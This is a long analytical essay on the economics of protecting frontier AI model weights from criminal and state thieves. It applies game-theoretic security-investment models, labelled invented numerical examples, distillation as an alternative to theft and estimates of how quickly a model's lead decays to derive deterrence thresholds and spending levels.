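Ebel and Mitra (2023), in *Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity and their Optimal Investment Decisions*, let the attacker choose how many attempts to make. They simplified a Cold War model of weapons deployment that dates from around 1951 at RAND. The defender moves first and spends z, which sets s, the chance that any one attempt succeeds. The attacker learns s and buys y attempts. (Economists call this a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits and a follower responds.) If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

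1 − (1 − s)^y

The attacker keeps adding attempts until the next one would cost more than it adds in expected gain. It makes none if s is at or below 1 − e^(−c/G). For the two invented thieves, the thresholds are 9.5% and just under 1%, slightly lower than c/G because Ebel and Mitra allow fractions of an attempt.

Above the threshold, the overall chance of theft is

1 − 1/[(G/c) × (−ln(1 − s))]

The table applies their formulas to the same two thieves.

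| Chance that one attempt succeeds | Criminal: attempts | Criminal: overall chance of theft | State: attempts | State: overall chance of theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.7 | 94% | 3.2 | 99% |
| 16% | 3.2 | 43% | 16 | 94% |
| 5% | 0 | 0% | 32 | 81% |
| 2% | 0 | 0% | 35 | 51% |
| Below 0.99% | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0% |

As security improves, the state at first makes more attempts. The number peaks at about 37, when each has a 2.7% chance of success, and then drops quickly to zero. Ebel and Mitra compare this to an arms race in which one side keeps matching the other until it can no longer justify the expense.

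They call the spending needed to reach the threshold the price of deterrence. The defender's best choice is always to pay that price, to spend a smaller amount and accept that attacks will continue, or to spend nothing extra. A small change in v can switch which choice is best. In one of their class II examples, a breach costs the defender $100,000 and gains the attacker $100,000, each attempt costs $10,000, and α is 0.0001. At v = 0.79, deterrence costs about $90,000 and prevents an expected loss of about $94,000, so the defender should pay. At v = 0.8, the price rises to about $95,000 while the expected loss hardly changes, so the defender should spend nothing.

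Gordon and Loeb's formula gives an optimal spend of about $26,000 in both cases, which is far too little at v = 0.79. At v = 0.8, spending that amount is worse than spending nothing, because the attacker responds with more attempts and the $26,000 prevents only about $11,000 of losses.

Ebel and Mitra conclude that the Gordon–Loeb model underestimates prudent spending over broad ranges of vulnerability, and that a risk-neutral defender may rationally spend almost as much as a breach would cost. The 1/e bound fails even though they assume that S is log-convex, because once the attacker responds, the chance of theft reaches zero at a finite level of spending. As spending approaches that level, each additional dollar removes a larger share of the remaining risk.

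The next table uses the invented AI example again, with v = 0.8, a 0.3 chance each year that the thief in question appears, and the simple thresholds of 10% and 1%.

| Thief and breach function | Developer's budget with t fixed | Price of deterrence | Best for the developer | Best for society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal, class I | $390 million | $700 million | Deter | Deter |
| Criminal, class II | $752 million | $932 million | Deter | Deter |
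| State, class I | $390 million | $7.9 billion | Spend nothing | Deter |
| State, class II | $752 million | $1.96 billion | Deter | Deter |

Spending $390 million against the state under class I would cut the overall chance of theft only from 99% to 94%. This would save the developer about $150 million, less than half of what it spent. Society's expected loss is $29.8 billion a year if the developer does nothing, so society would gain from paying the full $7.9 billion.

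These results depend heavily on whether repeated attempts are independent. A failed attempt may alert the developer, which can then block similar ones. If the state could make only one attempt, the chance of theft would be the chance that this attempt succeeds, and the $390 million would be worth spending. RAND's list of 38 attack methods suggests that a state has many ways to try, but 16 or 32 independent attempts in a year seems too many against a well-monitored company. Modest spending against a state is therefore probably worth more than Ebel and Mitra's model implies and less than Gordon and Loeb's implies.

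Deterrence also requires a good estimate of how much the attacker would gain. Suppose a government pays $7.9 billion to reduce the chance of success to 1% per attempt, assuming that the attacking state values the weights at $5 billion. If the state actually values them at $10 billion, it makes about 70 attempts, spends $3.5 billion and has a 50% chance of success. A safety margin would prevent this, at an additional cost of $8 billion under class I or about $300 million under class II.

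The thief's estimate also matters. Ebel and Mitra assume that the attacker knows s, perhaps from probing the system. Keeping defences secret makes them harder to get around, but a state that underestimates them may attack anyway. Ebel and Mitra also point out that each side could gain by spreading false estimates of what a breach would cost or yield.

### Attackers who invest in defeating the defence

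In Ebel and Mitra's model, the attacker can buy more attempts but cannot improve each attempt. In *The Adversarial Discount*, Bono (2026) lets the attacker invest in AI tools that make attacks more powerful against any target and make the specific defences the defender has bought less effective. For example, if the defender is good at detection, the attacker invests in evasion.

With one target and one scaling constant set to 1, the chance of a breach is

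q₀h / [q₀h + (1 − q₀)(1 + δd)]

where q₀ is the chance before either side invests, d is the defender's investment, h is the power of the attack and δ is the effectiveness of each unit of defence. As the attacker invests, h rises from 1 and δ falls.

A hypothetical example shows why the wearing-down matters. Suppose q₀ is 0.5 and δ starts at 1. A defender that buys 8 units cuts the chance of a breach from 50% to 10%. If the attacker's investment then doubles h, the chance rises to 18%. If it also halves δ, the chance rises to 29%, and the defender needs 34 units in total, instead of 8, to get back to 10%.

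The attacker gains more from wearing down a large defence than a small one, so the defender's spending gives the attacker a reason to spend too. Bono finds that the contest still settles at a single outcome if the effectiveness of defence does not fall too fast as the attacker invests. The attacker gives up at a moderate level of defence if defences are hard to wear down, but both sides keep spending heavily if defences are easy to wear down. A defender that starts late reaches the same outcome but suffers more breaches on the way.

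Defenders can use the same AI tools to attack their own systems and fix the weaknesses they find. Bono argues that this only partly solves the problem, because defenders have to test each fix and keep their services running, while attackers can adapt at once.

Bono does not fit the model to data, so a developer cannot use it to estimate how quickly its defences will lose their value. The model does suggest favouring defences that are hard for attackers to learn to defeat. Attackers can test their methods against commercial detection software until one works. A physical limit on how much data can leave a building gives them much less to probe, although they can still try to bribe someone to remove it.

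### Stopping short of deterrence

*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, October 2026) also has the defender move first. It models attacks on AI systems in use, such as a document with hidden instructions that hijack an AI assistant, rather than the theft of weights. The attacker searches for a weakness while the defender tries to find and fix it first. If the attacker wins, it benefits until the defender repairs the damage.

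The defender can pay to find weaknesses faster, to repair breaches faster, or both. The attacker gives up if

discovery rate × repair rate ≥ (attacker's gain per unit of time × search productivity) / cost of search

so fast repair can make up for slow discovery. With the repair rate held fixed, the best policy depends on the price of discovery. In the example that Majumdar and Chavan use for their experiments, the defender should buy enough discovery to deter the attacker if a unit costs 1 or less. Between 1 and 2, it should buy some and accept that attacks will continue. At 2 or more, it should make do with what it has. At a price of 1.5, for instance, it cuts the chance of a breach from one half to one third and stops there.

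Partial defence is more useful here than in Ebel and Mitra's examples because the attacker commits its effort in advance to a single race and can't keep trying until it wins. How often partial defence makes sense therefore depends on how the attacker works, and neither paper measures this.

Paying for repair can also be worthwhile when it prevents no breaches, because it can reduce the time spent under attack. In one of Majumdar and Chavan's comparisons, a defender that invests only in discovery and one that invests in both discovery and repair each suffer a breach 58% of the time, but adding repair reduces the expected time under attack from 0.58 units to 0.25.

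That result only partly applies to model weights. Fast repair helps if it shuts a thief out of the developer's network before the copying finishes, but it can't undo the theft once the thief has a complete copy.

### What a state would pay

The $5 billion valuation is the least certain figure in the state's calculation. Past espionage suggests that the returns can be very large. *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2020) studies the information that East German informants sent from the West between 1970 and 1989. It estimates that without this information, East Germany's productivity relative to West Germany's would have been 13.3% lower at the end of the Cold War. Most of the benefit came from a relatively small number of high-quality items, and the benefit was especially large in East German industries that were closer to the West German technological frontier.

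The American think tank ITIF (2020) reports, from a 2017 draft of the same study, that an €11 million programme produced returns of more than 500 to 1. Because that ratio already includes the failures, spying would have remained profitable until its success rate fell to about one five-hundredth of its actual level. The ratio is only a rough guide to the value of a single theft, because it describes a whole programme over many years and the productivity estimate changed between the draft and the published article.

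A state may value a model for military or intelligence uses, which have no market price. It may also want to end a rival's monopoly on a capability. For example, if the model has found a weakness in widely used encryption, a state that steals it learns which of its own systems to fix and which foreign ones to attack.

Stuxnet, the computer attack on Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, gives some idea of what a state will spend. Brundage cites a reported cost of around $1 billion. If each attempt to steal weights cost that much and success gained the state $5 billion, the state would give up once its chance of success fell below 20%. But Stuxnet's cost presumably included developing new tools, and a state that can reuse old ones may pay far less for each further attempt.

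The most a state should pay for a theft is the value of having the model minus what it would get from its best alternative. It could train its own model, distil the developer's model by training on its outputs, or wait for a comparable open model. The table shows how much these alternatives can matter if the model is worth $5 billion to the state, each attempt costs $50 million, and v is 0.8. All the figures are invented.

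| State's best alternative | Extra value of theft | Deterrence threshold | Price of deterrence, class I | Price of deterrence, class II |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $5 billion | 1% | $7.9 billion | $1.96 billion |
| Train an equal model for $3 billion | $3 billion | 1.7% | $4.7 billion | $1.73 billion |
| Get 80% of the value by distillation for $100 million | $1.1 billion | 4.5% | $1.7 billion | $1.29 billion |

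Training an equally capable model may take too long to be a real alternative to theft, especially for a state that is short of chips. But a chip shortage also reduces the value of stolen weights, because the thief needs chips to run them.

Distillation is widely used, and much of it is legitimate. In Senate testimony, Toner (2026) gives the example of Google, which distils its larger Gemini models to make the cheaper Gemini Flash. In written testimony to a House committee, however, Mahmood lists the distillation campaigns against American companies alongside traditional espionage as a way for Chinese companies to get near-frontier models "without costly innovation".

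In September 2026, a joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens. The agencies allege that distillation is the core of these companies' strategy, not a supplement to it, and say that it greatly shortens development and cuts the cost of training. They also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the value of the data obtained through distillation. China rejects such claims. Its embassy called an earlier White House accusation "pure slander", PC Gamer reported.

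If the agencies are right, distillation is a good substitute for theft for at least some buyers. But they say only that the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns, not that it directed them, and a company that wants a better commercial product may want different things from an intelligence service. Just Security, a law and policy publication, warns separately that extracted capabilities could reach Chinese military and intelligence systems. Brundage thinks people sometimes overstate what distillation can achieve, and notes that DeepSeek's R1 model still performed worse than OpenAI's best on various benchmarks.

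Measures against distillation could make theft more attractive. The agencies advise developers to subtly alter their responses to suspected distillers to "attenuate the payoffs". In the invented example, if this reduced the value of distillation from 80% of the model's worth to 40%, the state's best alternative to theft would become training its own model. The extra value of theft would rise from $1.1 billion to $3 billion, and the cost of deterrence under class I from $1.7 billion to $4.7 billion. The advice may still be right, since distillation is itself harmful, but a developer that follows it should also strengthen the protection of its weights.

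Outsiders can't distil a model that the developer keeps for internal use, because they can't query it. A state that can't train an equivalent of the newest unreleased models therefore has no quick substitute for stealing them, so for these models the 1% threshold is more realistic than the 4.5% one.

### Deter, delay, limit the damage or concede

A developer should deter a thief when deterrence costs less than the loss it would prevent. In the invented example, this is true of the criminal under both breach functions. The case for deterring real criminals is probably stronger, since they also face arrest and may have trouble selling what they steal. Deterrence may also work against states with only a moderate interest in the model.

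Brundage suggests that developers aim to make stealing the weights cost the most capable states much more than recreating them. A thief who pays c per attempt and succeeds with probability s spends c/s on average before succeeding. If each attempt costs $50 million and training an equal model costs $3 billion, theft costs more on average when s is below about 1.7%. Below that threshold, a state has no financial reason to steal the model, however much it values it, unless it needs the model sooner than it could train one.

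Bono doubts that states will stop attacking very valuable targets. In an extension of the model that allows several routes of attack, good detection makes complex attacks unprofitable, but such a state switches to simpler ones. The developer still gains if the simpler attacks are less likely to work, but the disappearance of one kind of attack does not prove that the state has been deterred.

When deterrence costs too much, delaying a thief can still help, partly because a model loses value as better ones appear and partly because the developer has more time to notice the intruder. Suppose, as an invented example, that the weights take up two terabytes and the defenders have a 20% chance each day of noticing that someone is copying them. At 100 megabits per second, copying takes just under two days, and the thief has a 66% chance of finishing unnoticed. If the developer limits the connection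 to 10 megabits per second, copying takes more than 18 days and the chance falls to under 2%. Limiting the connection would achieve nothing if nobody were watching, and it does not stop an insider who can carry out a disk.

Limiting the damage means reducing the loss from a successful theft. The developer can warn the government quickly, so that hospitals and others can patch the flaws the model can exploit. It can also leave dangerous knowledge out of the training data, which lowers the model's value to a thief who wants a weapon. A measure that halves the thief's gain doubles the deterrence threshold, and for the invented state it cuts the class I price of deterrence from $7.9 billion to $3.9 billion. Measures that reduce only the victims' losses don't make it cheaper to deter a thief who just wants to use the model, though they may still be worth buying.

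Brundage disagrees with people who would give up on defending against the most capable states. Their case, as Brundage describes it, is that the attacker needs to succeed only once and that the strictest security measures could destroy the advantage they are meant to protect. American AI companies, for example, could not require security clearances for everyone, because so many of their important staff are not citizens. Brundage responds that nuclear weapons remain usable, yet nobody has stolen one and used it on a city, and that companies routinely protect the private keys behind secure internet connections while billions of people rely on them. Neither example closely resembles a frontier model. The keys are small and rarely change, whereas developers constantly run, test and modify their models. But the examples do show that people can keep a valuable secret in use while giving few people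 access to it.

Brundage would concede most algorithmic secrets and the weights of less important models in order to concentrate on protecting the few models that matter most. The East German evidence supports this, since most of the benefit came from a small number of items. Concentrating on these models also limits the cost of delay, because only the teams working on them must follow the strictest rules.

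For the most valuable models, a developer can be better off not defending against a state even when society would benefit from that defense. The hypothetical class I developer should, for its own interests, spend $700 million to keep criminals out and nothing more to stop the state, which would still have about a 90% chance of success if it attacked. Society would gain from spending a further $7.2 billion to defend against the state, whether the developer or the government paid. If neither will pay, the developer could still postpone training the model. Leaving the model open to the state would cost society about $27 billion a year in expected losses, so training it before anyone can protect it would be worthwhile only if its benefits exceeded that amount.

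## Security when several developers hold similar models

So far, the developer in the hypothetical example has held the only model worth stealing. If four other companies hold equally useful models, a thief could steal one of those instead, so protecting the first developer's model may leave the public almost as exposed as before. How much that protection helps depends on how the developers' security efforts combine.

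### Total effort, weakest link and best shot

Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, distinguishes three ways in which efforts can combine, and illustrates them with the walls of a city:

- Total effort: protection depends on the sum of everyone's work, like a wall whose strength depends on what all the builders put in.
- Weakest link: protection depends on the smallest effort, because attackers come over the wall at its lowest point.
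- Best shot: protection depends on the largest effort, as when a city has several walls and only the highest one matters.

The weakest-link and best-shot rules go back to Hirshleifer's *From weakest-link to best-shot* (1983), an article on public goods, which people can enjoy whether or not they helped pay for them. Economists had traditionally assumed that contributions to such goods add up. Hirshleifer pointed out that sometimes any one person's failure can spoil the whole good, as one weak link can break a chain.

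In an invented example, two firms depend on one system, whose failure would cost the first firm $10 billion and the second $4 billion. The system is certain to fail if neither firm spends anything on security, and each $1 billion spent cuts the chance of failure to 37% (1/e) of what it was. If each firm acted alone, the first would spend $2.30 billion and accept a 10% chance of failure, while the second would spend $1.39 billion and accept a 25% chance.

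| How efforts combine | Who pays | Chance of failure | Chance that is best for the two firms together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total effort | First firm only, $2.30 billion | 10% | 7% |
| Weakest link | Both firms, $1.39 billion each | 25% | 14% |
| Best shot | First firm only, $2.30 billion | 10% | 7% |

If security depends on the firms' total effort, the firm that gains most per dollar pays for everything and the other free-rides. If it depends on the weakest link, the firm that gains least per dollar sets the level for both, because anything the other firm adds beyond that is wasted. Both could also stay at a lower level, even zero, since neither gains by raising its effort alone. Varian expects them to settle on the highest level they can sustain, which both prefer.

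Varian treats the best-shot case like the total-effort case, but with these figures best shot has a second equilibrium (an outcome in which neither firm would gain by changing only its own choice). If the second firm is spending $1.39 billion, the first would have to spend $2.30 billion to reduce the chance of failure from 25% to 10%. That would reduce its expected loss by only $1.5 billion, so it free-rides on the firm that has less to lose.

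Hirshleifer found that the usual underprovision of public goods is less severe in weakest-link settings and more severe in best-shot settings. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) confirmed this pattern experimentally in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*. People free-ride less when doing so makes everyone worse off, including themselves. Varian shows that identical firms in a weakest-link system can reach the level of protection that is best for the group. When firms have different costs, though, adding more of them makes the system less reliable, because the group is more likely to include one for which protection is very expensive.

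Lentso (2025), in *Optimal Cybersecurity Investment of an Interconnected Risk-Neutral Firm*, applies part of this to the Gordon–Loeb model. Two linked firms underinvest when security depends on the sum of their efforts, but the free riding disappears when it depends on the product.

AI developers face all three situations. Fixing flaws in open-source software they all run is close to a total-effort problem. Inventing a defence that the others can copy is a best-shot problem, so each developer has some reason to wait for another to do it. When several models have the same dangerous capability, keeping it from thieves depends on the weakest link. But the reassuring results about weakest links assume that the people harmed by a failure are the ones who could have prevented it, and most victims of a model theft would not be developers.

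### When any one of several models would do

Suppose two developers hold equally useful models and each has a 0.3 chance of having its weights stolen in a given year. (The 0.3 is invented, and it is the chance of a successful theft, whereas t is the chance of an attempt.) One developer then cuts its chance to 0.05.

Suppose two developers each face a 0.3 chance that an attack on their model succeeds, and one of them cuts its chance to 0.05. If a single thief picks the easier target, the overall chance of a theft stays at 0.3, because the thief goes to the other developer. If thieves attack both developers independently, the chance that at least one succeeds falls by 17.5 percentage points, from 0.51 (1 − 0.7 × 0.7) to 0.335 (1 − 0.7 × 0.95).

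The benefit shrinks further as more developers reach the same level. If five developers each have a 0.3 probability of theft and attacks are independent, the chance of at least one theft is 83%. One developer's improvement lowers it only to 77%, but if all five made the same improvement, it would fall to 23%.

The next table applies this to the main invented example with v = 0.8. It assumes that attacks are independent and that a second theft of a similar model adds nothing to the external loss. Under these assumptions, a theft from this developer does new harm to outsiders only if no rival loses its weights in the same year.

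| Rivals with a similar model | New external loss from a theft, on average | Social optimum, class I | Social optimum, class II |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $90 billion | $1.45 billion | $1.78 billion |
| One, with a 0.3 chance of theft | $63 billion | $1.22 billion | $1.64 billion |
| Four, each with a 0.3 chance | $22 billion | $771 million | $1.27 billion |
| Four, each with a 0.05 chance | $73 billion | $1.31 billion | $1.70 billion |
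| An equally capable open-weight model | $0 | $390 million | $752 million |

The best budget for society rises when rivals improve their security, because this developer's defences then protect something a thief can't easily get elsewhere. The developer's own optimum stays at $390 million under class I, or $752 million under class II, in every row. It has no commercial reason to respond to its rivals' improvement, so the gap between its spending and the best budget for society widens as rivals become more secure.

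The table probably understates the value of security when different groups steal the models. Two thefts by the same state may do little more harm than one. But if a state steals one model and a criminal group steals another, they will use the models differently, and the total harm may be close to the sum of what each theft would cause alone. In that case, a developer that protects its own weights prevents most of the harm their theft would cause, however well its rivals protect theirs.

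### Breaches that pass from one company to another

A rival's weak security can also put a developer's own weights at risk. *Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2002) begins with airlines, which can screen the bags their own passengers check in but usually accept transferred bags on trust. The bag containing the bomb that destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie in 1988 went from Malta through Frankfurt to the plane in London, and nobody inspected it at either transfer airport.

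In Kunreuther and Heal's model, two identical firms each decide whether to buy protection. Suppose that protection costs 180 and a breach costs 1,000. An unprotected firm has a 0.2 chance of a direct breach, which protection eliminates. If the other firm is unprotected, there is also a 0.2 chance of a breach through that firm, which a firm's own protection doesn't prevent. A second breach does no further damage. (Their own example uses a protection cost of 185 and a 0.1 chance of a breach through the other firm.) The table gives the first firm's expected cost.

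| | Second firm protects | Second firm does not |
|---|---|---|
| First firm protects | 180 | 380 |
| First firm does not | 200 | 360 |

The 380 is 180 spent on protection plus an expected loss of 200 from breaches through the other firm. The 360 is an expected loss of 200 from direct breaches plus 160 from breaches through the other firm, which add to the loss only in the 80% of cases without a direct breach.

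If the second firm protects itself, the first should do so too, because its total cost is 180 with protection and 200 without. If the second firm is unprotected, the first should also go without, since protection would raise its total cost from 360 to 380. There are therefore two equilibria: both firms protect themselves, at a combined cost of 360, or neither does, at a combined cost of 720. Protection is worth less to a firm with an unprotected neighbour because the firm may pay for it and suffer the same loss anyway. In this example, its value drops from 200 to 160, which is below its price of 180.

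A group in the bad equilibrium can tip into the good one if enough members protect themselves that the rest find it worthwhile to follow. With two firms, one is enough. Kunreuther and Heal find that in a computer network where one infected machine can infect all the others, every additional unprotected member makes protection less worthwhile. With five firms and the same probabilities, protection is worth 200 to a firm if the other four are protected, 160 if one of them is not, 128 if two are not, 102 if three are not and 82 if none of them is protected. At a price of 180, four firms have to protect themselves before the fifth will. At a price of 120, two are enough, because each of the remaining three then faces only two other unprotected firms.

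Heal and Kunreuther (2007), in *Modeling interdependent risks*, define the minimum critical coalition as the smallest group whose investment in security would lead all the others to invest too. They show that winning over this group is also the cheapest way to reach the equilibrium in which everyone invests. A company or industry body that wanted to start this process would not need to persuade or pay every developer.

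A breach is most likely to spread between AI developers through something they share. Several developers may rent machines from the same cloud provider, use the same security software or hire the same data-labelling contractors. Employees who change jobs know how their former employer guards its weights. The break-ins at Fireworks and the unauthorised access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview both came through outside companies. Bono notes that when attackers compromise a supplier, as in the SolarWinds attack, the breach automatically spreads to the supplier's customers.

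However, these links would have to be strong to produce the trap in Kunreuther and Heal's model. If the chance of a breach through the other firm were 0.02 instead of 0.2, protection would be worth 196 when the other firm is unprotected and 200 when it is protected. There would then be two equilibria only if protection cost between 196 and 200. Rival developers have few direct connections, and each can limit what its suppliers can reach, much as the Israeli airline El Al screened transferred bags itself. Fear of a rival's weak security is therefore unlikely to explain much underinvestment in protecting weights.

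Shared suppliers raise the separate problem of who should do the protecting. *Network Security and Contagion* (Acemoglu, Malekian and Ozdaglar, 2013) describes a hub connected to four outer members, which could represent a cloud provider and four developers. An attack hits one of the five at random and spreads to any neighbour that isn't immune. In one equilibrium, the outer members make themselves completely immune, and the hub, which then faces little risk, chooses only a 20% chance of immunity. The best plan for the group is the reverse, with a fully immune hub and a 20% chance of immunity for each outer member.

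The group's best plan allows four times as many infections as the equilibrium, an average of 0.64 per attack instead of 0.16, but costs less overall because it saves more on protection. If an infection costs its victim 1, the model's cost function gives a total of 1.04 for the plan and 1.44 for the equilibrium. These totals exclude harm to outsiders. If each infection also cost other people 9, the total would be 6.8 for the plan and 2.9 for the equilibrium, and the cheapest choice would be full immunity for all five, at 1.57. So strong defences at both the developers and their cloud provider may seem wasteful to the members but still be worthwhile for society.

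### Protection that sends the thief to a rival

In the two-developer example, a thief always attacks the easier target. At first the two are equally easy, and an attack on either has a 0.3 chance of success, so each developer has a 0.15 chance of losing its weights. If one developer cuts an attack's chance of success to 0.05, the thief attacks its rival instead, so its own risk falls to zero and the rival's doubles to 0.3. If a theft costs its victim $10 billion, the first developer saves an expected $1.5 billion a year, the rival loses the same amount, and the public gains nothing.

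Cutting the chance to 0.29 would have achieved the same thing at far lower cost. But the rival could then cut its own to 0.28, and the first developer would have to respond. This race can lead firms to spend more on security than is best for them as a group, whereas the usual conclusion is that they spend too little.

Acemoglu and colleagues model such a race with an attacker that observes everyone's security before choosing whom to attack. In their example, two connected agents each choose a 66% chance of immunity, although 63% would be best for the pair. They prove that agents in a symmetric network overinvest if the attacker can switch targets easily. If switching is difficult enough, the agents underinvest, because each ignores the infections it would pass on.

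The overinvestment in this example is small, and it too disappears once harm to outsiders is included. If each infection also cost outsiders a fifth of what it cost the victim, the best level would rise to about 67%, making the agents' 66% slightly too low. With an externality ratio of 9, as in the main invented example, the best level would be 92%. A race among AI developers could therefore lead them to spend more on security than is best for the industry and still leave the public with too little protection. The race would even help the public, as long as developers compete by making theft harder and not just by appearing harder to steal from.

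Diversion also depends on whether thieves can see the protection. Kunreuther and Heal contrast a burglar alarm advertised with a sign, which sends burglars next door, with LoJack, a hidden tracking device for cars. Thieves can't tell which cars have LoJack, so it makes stealing any car riskier. They cite the economists Ayres and Levitt, who found that an extra LoJack in a high-crime area could bring society benefits worth as much as 15 times its cost, with less than a tenth of the total benefit going to the car's owner.

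In *The Need For Public Policy Interventions in Information Security*, Pym, Swierzbinski and Williams model attackers who know how vulnerable targets are on average but can't tell them apart. Attacks continue until the expected reward from another one no longer covers its cost. Suppose ten firms each have a 30% chance of losing to an attack, and attackers give up when the average falls below 28%. If one firm cuts its own chance to 5%, the average falls to 27.5% and the attacks on all ten end. That firm pays the whole cost but gets only a tenth of the benefit, so Pym and colleagues conclude that firms spend too little on security.

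Frontier developers are more like a house with an alarm sign than a car with a hidden tracker. There are few of them, they are well known, and a state can probe each one for months before choosing a target. Some defences do stay hidden, such as monitoring that might expose an attacker's tools, and these should make thieves more cautious about every developer. The model of Pym and colleagues fits criminals who scan thousands of companies for the same flaw better than it fits a foreign intelligence service.

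There is little evidence on how firms respond in practice. Shim (2010), in *Interdependent Risk and Cyber Security*, reaches a similar theoretical result, that firms spend too much on protection against targeted attacks such as hacking and too little on protection against untargeted ones such as viruses. In Korean surveys from 2007 and 2008, however, firms that had experienced targeted attacks invested less in security than firms that had experienced untargeted ones. Shim counts this as support for part of the theory, but hackers may have chosen firms that spent little. We also can't tell from this comparison whether either group spent more or less than the best amount for society.

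Similar models are rarely identical, so a thief also has to weigh value against difficulty. Bono argues that attackers choose the target with the highest expected value, which may not be the easiest to steal from. Suppose a state values the leading model at $5 billion and has a 10% chance of stealing it, while it values the runner-up at $1 billion and has a 40% chance. An attack on the leader is worth $500 million on average and an attack on the runner-up is worth $400 million, so the state attacks the leader. If the leader cuts the chance of theft to 7%, an attack on it is worth only $350 million, and the state attacks the runner-up instead.

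The public gains something from this switch. If theft of the leading model would cost outsiders $90 billion and theft of the runner-up $20 billion (also invented figures), their expected loss from the attack falls from $9 billion to $8 billion. If the state had kept attacking the leader, the expected loss would have fallen to $6.3 billion. Diversion therefore wastes less of the leader's spending when the thief's second choice is a much less dangerous model.

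### Sharing threat intelligence

Some security spending protects rivals instead of exposing them. One example is spending on threat intelligence, which is information about who is attacking and how, such as the addresses attackers use or the traces their tools leave. A strange login at one developer may look like an accident, but if it also appears at two others within a week, it looks like a coordinated attack. Bono distinguishes a company's ability to connect signals across its own systems, which it can buy, from the ability to spot patterns across many companies, which no company can buy alone.

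Shared intelligence is a public good, so Bono expects developers to share too little of it. Suppose each of five developers would have to spend $10 million a year to collect and share intelligence, and each contribution would save every developer $4 million. A contribution would save $20 million in total, twice its cost, but the contributor would save only $4 million, so it does not share. Sharing can also embarrass a developer, because reporting an intrusion reveals to competitors that its defences failed.

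Bono concludes that defenders spend too much on private defence and too little on shared intelligence, and that moving money from private defence to shared intelligence would help. He adds this economic argument to a model with a single defender, and says that nobody has derived it formally for many defenders. For model weights, the case for shared intelligence deserves more confidence than the claim about private defence, because it rests on standard public-good reasoning and becomes stronger when outsiders' losses count. The claim that defenders overspend on private defence becomes weaker, for the same reason that the overinvestment in the work of Acemoglu and colleagues disappears. A developer that funded intelligence sharing by cutting its own defences could leave the public worse off.

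A handful of developers should find intelligence sharing easier to organise than thousands of ordinary companies would. They can agree to share only with those that share in return, and each can notice if another stops contributing. However, Bono points out that shared intelligence does not stop a compromised supplier from passing a breach to its customers, and only helps detect what the attacker does next.

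### One leader or several near-equals

If one developer is clearly ahead, a thief who wants its capabilities has to steal them from that developer. Cutting the chance of theft from 0.3 to 0.05 then gives the public the full benefit of the 25-percentage-point reduction, and the earlier calculations for a single developer apply with little change. Rivals' security matters mainly because of shared suppliers. The newest unreleased models, such as Anthropic's Model 2, fit this case best, provided no other company secretly has an equivalent.

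If several developers hold models of nearly equal capability, the public's protection against the capabilities those models share depends on the least secure developer. If an open-weight model has the same capabilities, anyone can download it, so securing the closed models protects the public only from what they can do beyond the open one. Developers still have their own reasons to prevent theft, and a thief who can choose among them gives each a further reason to be more secure than the others.

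Most models sold to the public are probably closer to this second case, because Brundage and, separately, Bengio and colleagues estimate that leads last months, not years. A model may therefore start out as the only one of its kind but have near-equals within months, so strong security benefits the public most early on.

When developers hold similar models, it also matters which one improves its security. If one has a 0.05 chance of theft and the other 0.3, and the budget can reduce either figure by four percentage points, the better choice is the less secure developer. With independent attacks, improving its security lowers the overall chance of a theft by 3.8 points, compared with 2.8 for the more secure developer. If the thief always picks the easier target, the reductions are four points and zero. This difference is the main economic argument for common minimum standards, which act on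 the least secure developer first.

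## How the falling value of a model changes what to spend

If a developer's lead lasts only months, a theft just after training ends costs the developer much more than one a year later. The calculations so far use a private loss of $10 billion regardless of when the theft happens. If the loss shrinks over time, it is worth spending less to protect any one model, but the developer's loss and everyone else's may shrink at different speeds.

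### How quickly a lead disappears

How far open-weight models lag behind closed ones is one measure of how long a model stays valuable, because customers and thieves can use a free equivalent instead. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared models on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which scores old and new models on a common scale. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

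Other estimates are similar. The research group Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months on its own index, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gets 4.4 months from data on the length of tasks models can complete. The lag isn't clearly shrinking, since Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives about three months for October 2025.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that open models lagged closed ones by four to seven months in hacking ability in mid-2026, compared with six to ten months previously. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, gives a figure at the top of that range for a newer open model, GLM-5.3. That is longer than Epoch AI's general lag, but the US government's testing centre, CAISI, found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, lagged less in hacking than overall. It matched a closed model from February 2026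 on hacking but only one from December 2025 overall.

All these lags start from the day a closed model became publicly available. A thief can steal the weights earlier, as soon as training ends, so stolen weights can go without an open equivalent for longer than the lag.

Developers also make their own models obsolete. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元, in *平均6天一个新旗舰！大模型更新快到人类跟不上了* (2026), counted 14 flagship models from Anthropic and OpenAI in the first 265 days of 2026, or one every 19 days. But that count mixes several product lines, and successive versions of Anthropic's Opus model came about two months apart. Since February 2024, the typical model to reach first place on Epoch AI's index has stayed there for about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*.

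Customers move quickly to new models. Cawley (2026), in *Teams are moving to new models*, reports data from Vercel, a web-hosting company, that put the half-life of AI models at six weeks. People who have left an old model for a better one are unlikely to buy a stolen copy of the old one, so the sales lost to a theft may fall almost this fast. But Vercel's customers are mostly software teams, which can switch easily. The cost of investigating a breach and regaining customers' trust may not depend on the age of the stolen model.

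Prices are another measure of how fast a model loses value. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of reaching a given score on tests of science, mathematics and programming fell by a factor of five to ten a year between April 2024 and November 2025. On the science test, it fell 31-fold a year for the highest scores and only 1.7-fold for the lowest.

An older Epoch AI estimate ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold. Gundlach and colleagues get lower figures partly because they count the cost of running the whole test, which includes the extra tokens that newer models often use per answer.

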